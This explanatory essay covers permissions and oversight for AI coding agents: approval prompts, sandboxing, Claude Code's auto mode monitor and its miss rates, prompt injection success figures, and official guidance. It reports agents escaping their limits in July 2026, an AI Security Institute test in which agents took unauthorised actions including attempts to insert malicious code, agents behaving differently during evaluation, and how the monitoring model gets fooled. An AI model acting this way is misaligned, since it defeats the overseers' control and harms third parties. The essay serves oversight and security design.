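*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a list of common risks published by the software security non-profit OWASP, argues for narrow permissions. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a system do damage when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. One of its examples is a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. Another is a tool that deletes documents without asking the user. OWASP recommends removing every tool and permission the task doesn't need, and requiring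 approval for high-impact actions.

Restricting a model's permissions can prevent harmful actions even when nobody knows what would cause them. If an agent cannot delete files, neither a prompt injection nor a misunderstanding can make it delete them. When a task requires a dangerous action, the agent asks the user to approve it, since the user knows best what they meant.

Anthropic has put most of its effort into the second position, which gives an agent wide freedom inside strong isolation. Isolation doesn't depend on a person staying alert, and the agent can retry failed attempts without interrupting anyone. However, Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to a project can still damage it.

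A third position is that an agent's permissions should grow with evidence of its reliability. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sets out this position. An agent starts with little access, gains more as its operators learn its limits, and loses some after a failure. This seems sensible because operators can rarely predict what an agent will need or where it will go wrong.

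But a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 tasks, on average, still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without one (0.99^300). The record also covers only the kinds of task the agent has done, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents at the highest of five levels of autonomy. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. At the first level, a program only displays what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between paths that the developer laid out. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue working. At the fifth, it writes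 new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risk rises with each level of autonomy because people give up more control. A developer who supplies all the functions can leave out the dangerous ones, but cannot foresee everything a model might write for itself. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Supporters of full autonomy hope it will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a system that could do this.

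"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" describes full autonomy in two ways, and a ban would cover more systems under one than the other. Its table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ChatGPT running code to add up a spreadsheet. Its text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A code interpreter in a sandbox has such constraints, so it would be allowed. The narrower definition is much easier to defend, but it depends on the constraints holding. OpenAI had not decided to give its agents full autonomy in July 2026, but they escaped the limits it had placed on them.

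### What people do with approval prompts

Narrow permissions depend on people reading the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

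The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers might do better on their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the result would have to be far off for approval prompts to look like a dependable safeguard.

Yan (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions on average.

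Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, while Claude Code's users may see hundreds in a day, many of them technical commands. That probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's study. The two studies also involved different actions, and a lounge pass is easier to judge than a line of code.

In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and flagged the doubtful ones for the user. It flagged all seven, but users blocked only 53.9% of them, so every failure in this group was a person approving an action the model had flagged.

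A third group wrote standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". The group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, but Yan added later recruits to this group alone, so the comparison was not fully random. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

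People describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving each action defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

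User review can also fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. A request to run a project's setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information about other steps. For example, whether an upload is harmless or a leak may depend on what an earlier step put in the file.

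More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires a little with each request. If the agent asks about everything, the reviewer has stopped paying attention by the time a dangerous request arrives. This is a calculation, not a study of real people, but it fits the falling scores of Anthropic's testers well.

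Asking users to approve larger decisions may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely more about taste than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Yet according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products still show the user a raw command on a single line.

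### Automatic approval

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in 2026, replaces most permission prompts with checks by a second model. Claude can read files and edit the project without a check, because users can review and undo those edits. The second model checks other actions, including most shell commands, against the user's request and a list of categories of dangerous actions.

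In the case of the branches, it would block the command because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to reverse. Claude would get the reason and look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The reviewing model doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the longer reasoning step cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of real oversteps that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

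Other tests produced very different error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks for Anthropic to defend against and then tried others that Anthropic had not seen. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode with tasks that made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the figures from that study.

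| Test | Share of dangerous actions that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 simulated data thefts | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research: attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, so the results in the table aren't directly comparable. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from scenarios chosen to be hard and partly reflects file edits that auto mode doesn't check, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. Still, ambiguous instructions like the request about the branches are common. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the action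 as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Even so, auto mode did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Adding such a tester to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful reviewer who knows the project might add much more, and Anthropic recommends that people review changes to important live systems.

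Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which hands the final decision on borderline actions to a separate agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*). Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid to compare the two products, tested prompt injections hidden in outside content. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access.

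None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the OpenAI results are better evidence that automatic review helps. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review.

By the autumn, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default on every plan. A downloaded project cannot switch it on through its own settings file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when the feature was new, recommended running it in an isolated environment. That advice is still sound, because a sandbox limits the damage from whatever the second model misses.

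### What restriction costs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that fails because a library is out of date. The agent needs a network connection to download the new version, write access to the project to save the fix, and permission to run commands to test it. Without these, it can only give advice, and the developer has to do most of the work.

Prompts also take time. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, 200 prompts in a day would take about 26 minutes, not counting interruptions to other work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox avoids most of these prompts in internal use. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and a task that needs the network or the host may not work inside it.

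Many users respond by removing the limits. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without the user's approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, were also moving toward removing the limits before the company adopted auto mode.

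A strict rule gives no protection once users switch it off, so a designer has to compare rules as people will actually use them. This is the strongest practical argument for automatic approval, even though it fails to block some harmful actions.

Users who loosen the limits are not always being careless. An Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by jc-aiwiki, found that full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, concludes that users gave models less freedom than the models could handle. However, that conclusion is about the models' ability, and even a very able agent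 can delete the wrong branches.

Anthropic also reports benefits from fewer interruptions. Among its business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the feature produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude worked nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. Neither figure measures the quality of the code, and keen users may already have been more productive.

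Most coding tasks don't need sensitive data or root access, so withholding them rarely hinders the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access, but 82.2% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment. A reasonable starting point is to remove the access that ordinary work doesn't need, let the agent work freely in a sandbox, and reserve human review for the few actions that nobody can undo.

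### What official guidance asks of deployed agents

The six agencies are stricter than this. In guidance published in May 2026, they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also say agents must not change their own permissions. In their example, a purchasing agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can use the agent's access to approve payments, and the logs look normal.

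Few companies would call their private source code non-sensitive, so a strict reading of the guidance would rule out much of what coding agents do today. The guidance is also not entirely consistent, because it later recommends that several agents and a person jointly approve high-stakes actions. It is probably best read as advice on where to start.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, said at the time that if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, "it is not ready for deployment", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC later issued more practical interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August.

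According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC advises organisations to first work out how much autonomy a task needs. It distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves in advance, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that work without human review. Higher-risk uses need human oversight as well as technical limits. Every agent should run in a sandbox, with network access off by default where possible and only the connections it needs switched on.

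The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when staff can respond, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. This is an easy way to give an agent more autonomy as evidence accumulates. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to stop an agent immediately, including by cutting its network connection.

These recommendations, like NIST's advice to plan for malicious output, put the main limits outside the model. Microsoft has also drafted rules for the model's own conduct. Its Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

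That last rule addresses what went wrong in July, when agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways around their limits. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. A model may also fail to follow a written rule, so the rule cannot replace a sandbox.

### Laboratory tests and proposed law

Tests of dangerous abilities need different rules. A company selling an agent can keep its safeguards on and ask the customer to approve risky actions, but a laboratory testing the worst a model could do may remove those safeguards, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym. Asking a person to approve each step would spoil the measurement, and nobody could keep up with hundreds of agents. The agent should therefore have great freedom inside the test and almost none outside it, so strong isolation is the only workable position of the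 four.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published figures from the test in July 2026 in which it had left internet access open. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that these included attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

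The rate of ten in 122 is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same, since these agents were told to solve a hacking problem. It is more useful for deciding how laboratories should run such tests. For especially risky work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with the tools and information downloaded beforehand. In October, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training its most powerful models.

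So far, laboratories mostly set these rules for themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposals concern how companies develop models and do not cover the permissions of a customer's coding agent, such as whether it may delete a branch.

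David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could afford assessments and outside testers more easily than a small competitor. That is a good reason to limit such a law to the largest developers and to keep them from choosing their own evaluators, but a weaker reason to have no outside checks, since OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June and let the work continue.
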